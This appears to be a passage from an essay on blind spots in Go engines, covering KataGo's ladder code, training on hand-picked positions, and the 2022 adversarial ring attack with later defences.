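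Liberty counts did not noticeably improve ladder reading, because the groups in a ladder start small. Wu's ladder code therefore follows the sequence of ataris to its end and marks the stones that cannot escape.

The code does this anew for each position the network evaluates. Without this code, the search has to solve the same ladder in every variation where it appears, which can be hundreds of times in one position. A human reads the ladder once and rereads it only when a new stone might change the result.

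With these planes, KataGo stopped misplaying common ladders, as far as Wu could tell. In Sigaty's follow-up to the seven-network test, the KataGo network that found the answer in 252 playouts had only 15 blocks. According to *How LZ reads out ladders*, the network needed just three of those playouts to work out what would follow Q14, Leela Zero's mistaken choice.

The planes also made KataGo worse at handling the rare positions in which a player should chase a group along a failing ladder because the forcing moves gained on the way kill a different group at the other end. Lee Sedol once played a famous game of this kind. A network with the ladder result in its input tends to rate the chase poorly, so the search spends less effort on it than it would without that information. Wu accepted this because he thought ordinary ladders were at least a hundred times more common. That is a sensible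 way to raise average strength, but it does not allow for an opponent who deliberately seeks out the rare positions.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu's paper on KataGo, measures how much the Go-specific help contributed. In a training run of about two days without these inputs and two minor rules about passing, the network finished roughly 160 Elo points below the standard version and needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same level. The test removed the inputs and rules together, so the ladder code's share of the difference is unknown. It also measured average strength, which is a poor guide to how often a network misreads a ladder.

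KataGo therefore only partly gave up the ideal that Pascutto had followed with Leela Zero. It started from random play, and its main run used no human games. Whether a ladder works follows from the rules, and the planes don't encode whether capturing the stones is worth a move. But Wu knew to write ladder code only because people had already noticed that networks misread ladders. The same method can't fix a weakness that nobody has found or that nobody knows how to put into code.

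### Making self-play try unlikely moves

One of KataGo's other changes needed no knowledge of Go. Wu noticed that the random noise AlphaGo Zero had added to its priors in self-play often had no effect, because a good move could look bad on its first playout and the search would drop it before exploring far enough to reveal its value.

KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts in self-play to any candidate move that has received at least one. The minimum is

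√(2 · P · N)

where P is the move's prior after the noise and N is the number of playouts so far. Suppose the noise raises a move's prior from 1 in 10,000 to 5%, and its first evaluations are 0.5 below those of the favoured move. In a search of 1,000 playouts, the ordinary formula with KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1 would give the move three playouts. The guarantee gives it ten. If the move still looks bad, KataGo subtracts the extra playouts before training, so the network does not learn to recommend it.

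This helps the engine find a surprising move like Lee's wedge during training, but only when the noise happens to pick the right move. Both the noise and the guarantee apply only to the move about to be played.

KataGo adds no noise to its search in match games. It initially values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the position's average result, so with the paper's settings it may not try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 until after about 3.3 million playouts. The search is therefore unlikely to find anything that training missed.

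### Training on known blind spots

Some weaknesses are too intricate to fix with a short piece of code. The "flying dagger", an opening sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, begins with a corner invasion and can spread into a fight in several directions. Players have to find odd-looking moves to avoid falling behind. The forum post *Flying dagger tesujis* describes some of the lines as outright blind spots for engines that train without aid.

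Wu dealt with the flying dagger by starting some of KataGo's self-play games from positions that people had chosen. KataGo learned from the results as it would from any other game. In some positions Wu also supplied a hint, an unexpected move that the search had to examine in depth. If the move turned out badly, KataGo did not learn to play it.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a 2020 release, contains networks trained with 5% to 10% of this outside material. They were meant to handle the flying dagger much better, but were possibly slightly weaker in games against earlier KataGo networks. The release notes suggest that this was because the new networks also had to learn shapes that rarely arise in self-play. A developer who accepts a new version only if it beats the previous one could therefore reject a repair that works.

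Later evidence suggests that the extra positions fixed KataGo's weakness in the flying dagger. FAR AI trained its transformer-based engine with a recipe similar to KataGo's but left these positions out. When Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, opened with the flying dagger in a test game, the engine apparently showed the same weakness. It was also weaker than KataGo in general, so the comparison is imperfect.

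Harder positions took far more training. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes an attempt to teach KataGo problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical Japanese collection. In this problem, one enormous fight fills the board. KataGo started about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem and played the other 30% as ordinary games so that it would not forget how to play. Jane Street was not sure beforehand that an engine could learn the problem well, since large fights and unusual shapes were known weaknesses. It would be impractical to train an engine this much on every position it might misjudge.

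### The ladder KataGo still misread in 2021

In December 2021, sunshower, a newcomer to the Life in 19x19 forum, posted a position in which KataGo relied on a ladder that didn't work, even with its ladder code in place (*KataGo Ladder Blindness*, 2021). sunshower had found the position about six months earlier in a game against Leela Zero and waited to see whether further training would correct the error. The highest-rated 40-block network still recommended a move that sunshower considered a game-losing blunder, even after more than 500,000 playouts.

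Another member could not find the ladder at first, because it appeared only several moves into the variation that KataGo wanted to play. Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic that creates a ladder breaker. The ladder planes show whether a ladder works in the current position, but not whether the opponent can first play a move that breaks it. The corner cut at G2, which made a failing ladder work, had exposed the same limit in 2020.

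More worryingly, an older network handled the position correctly. Both networks received ladder results from code, so the difference must come from what they had learned since. sunshower asked whether continued training could introduce new blind spots, and this case suggests that it can, at least in single positions. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers to fit millions of positions, so it can undo a correct judgement that recent games have not tested.

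Wu called it "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading", and offered to see whether it would make a useful training sample. One position can't show whether he was right. His description fits if KataGo read most deep ladder breakers correctly and missed this one, but if it regularly missed them, an opponent could have aimed for such positions. Nobody in the thread tested similar positions, and training on this one would not have answered the question.

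A feature in KataGo's October 2025 release reduces the engine's need to solve the same tactic again from scratch. If a user steps forward through a variation until the engine finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is far more likely to find the tactic from the earlier position. Someone still has to lead the engine to the move, so the feature is more useful for analysing finished games than for playing.

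### The ring attack of 2022

All of these repairs began with a person noticing an error. In 2022 researchers from FAR AI, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, trained a program to find errors instead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how their program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The program's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The training therefore rewarded the program for beating this one opponent, whether or not it became good at Go.

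The first version of the attacking program won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on the official count. This worked almost every time against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained the attacking program again. The second version exposed a much more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

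The diagram shows a small ring. X is the victim and O the attacker.

```
     A   B   C   D   E   F   G
7    .   O   O   O   O   O   .
6    O   X   X   X   X   X   O
5    O   X   O   O   *   X   O
4    O   X   X   X   X   X   O
3    .   O   O   O   O   O   .
```

The attacker has stones inside the victim's ring and a second ring around it, which leaves the victim's ring a single liberty, marked with an asterisk. The attacker can play there to capture all 12 stones of the ring. The victim can save them by playing there first, which captures the two stones inside. In the real games the rings were much larger, and KataGo usually had several ways to avoid the capture but did not use them in time. Its win estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

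The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 playouts per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Training the program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won because of a specific defect in KataGo, not because it was good at Go in general. In more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a beginner, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it.

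The researchers then tested it against two other engines without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 playouts per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These win rates are low, and too close to show which engine was more vulnerable. But a beginner should win no games at these settings, and the program was at a disadvantage because its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

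A human could adapt better than the program. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest engine available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the researchers, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone.

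Leela Zero lost to Pelrine too, at 100,000 playouts per move. By move 61 Pelrine had set up the group that the ring would form around. The encirclement was complete at move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring then by capturing one of the groups outside it, but it did not, and it resigned after move 199. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, the open-source engine Sai and Tencent's FineArt (JueYi in Chinese).

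### Move 78, ladders and the ring compared

The ring attack is a full exploit because a player can win with it repeatedly by deliberately steering an engine into a blind spot. The earlier failures came close to being exploits in some respects.

| | Move 78 | Ladders | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Nobody outside DeepMind could test it | To some extent, against Leela Zero | Yes, by a program and by people |
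| Other engines | KataGo judges the position correctly | Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Minigo and others | KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt |
| Decided games | One, with help from AlphaGo's later moves | Some games between engines, but none of ELF OpenGo's 20 against top professionals | Yes, in most games against KataGo |
| More search | Did not help for eight moves | Usually helped, with stubborn exceptions | Helped, but not enough |

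Move 78 depended on one arrangement of stones, which Lee could not have recreated in another game. DeepMind's test games suggest that AlphaGo misjudged other positions too, but no one had a method for steering it into them.

Ladders are much easier to reproduce, because they arise from common openings. However, misreading one usually did not lose a superhuman engine enough points to cost it the game, and ELF OpenGo misread one against a professional and still won. Capturing the engine's ring of stones gains the attacker dozens of points late in the game, when the engine has little left on the board with which to recover. The ring can also form in different places and sizes, and the attacker does not need an exact sequence of moves. Yudkowsky's "Kasparov Window" was therefore still open in 2022, although KataGo was far above human level.

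Search made less difference to the ring than to most ladders. Leela Zero's network 195 gave up its bad ladder after 11,000 playouts. Against the ring attack, KataGo did better with more search but still lost most of the time:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two results is small enough to be due to chance. At 10 million playouts, a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

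The researchers also examined ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 playouts to an earlier version of the attacker. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could still have won. With 50,000 playouts, KataGo chose correctly in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 it chose correctly in eight. More search therefore helped, and these results alone would have been encouraging.

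But after training against opponents that searched more, the attacker set traps that took more moves to complete. In a sample of 25 wins over KataGo using 10 million playouts, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games at 1,600 playouts. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million playouts, it still chose a losing move with a billion. These positions are harder than average because they come only from games that KataGo had lost despite a large search.

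### Defences up to late 2026

Wu treated the ring as he had treated the flying dagger. In December 2022 KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had picked by hand from the attacker's games. He spent hours adding pairs of nearly identical positions in which the ring had more liberties in one than in the other. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the retrained attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts.

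Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first of these other defences alternated for nine rounds between training the attacker and training KataGo against it. The second replaced the convolutional network with a transformer.

| Engine | Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo-style search, playouts per move |
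|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of training on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from the newest attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer engine | No convolutional blocks | 78% | 65,536 |

Nearly all the effective attacks still used a ring. The main exception got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it recapturing. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 playouts, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

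Humans find the rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a network trained on some of them did not reliably handle new ones. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong discussion of these results, KataGo's developer pointed out that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large. The network has to handle all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

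By late 2026, developers could stop any attack they already knew and make new ones harder to find, but no published defence had withstood an attacker trained against it. The nine-round defence came closest in one respect, since a fresh attacker's win rate against it fell from 81% at 512 playouts to 4% at 4,096. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of its games at 65,536 playouts. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, still listed ELF OpenGo's problems with ladders and the attacks on KataGo as unresolved flaws of engines trained this way. The strongest published attacks are on networks from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo has since moved to larger networks, including one it adopted for self-play in April 2026. These are stronger players, but their resistance to the ring remains unmeasured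 without new attacks on them.
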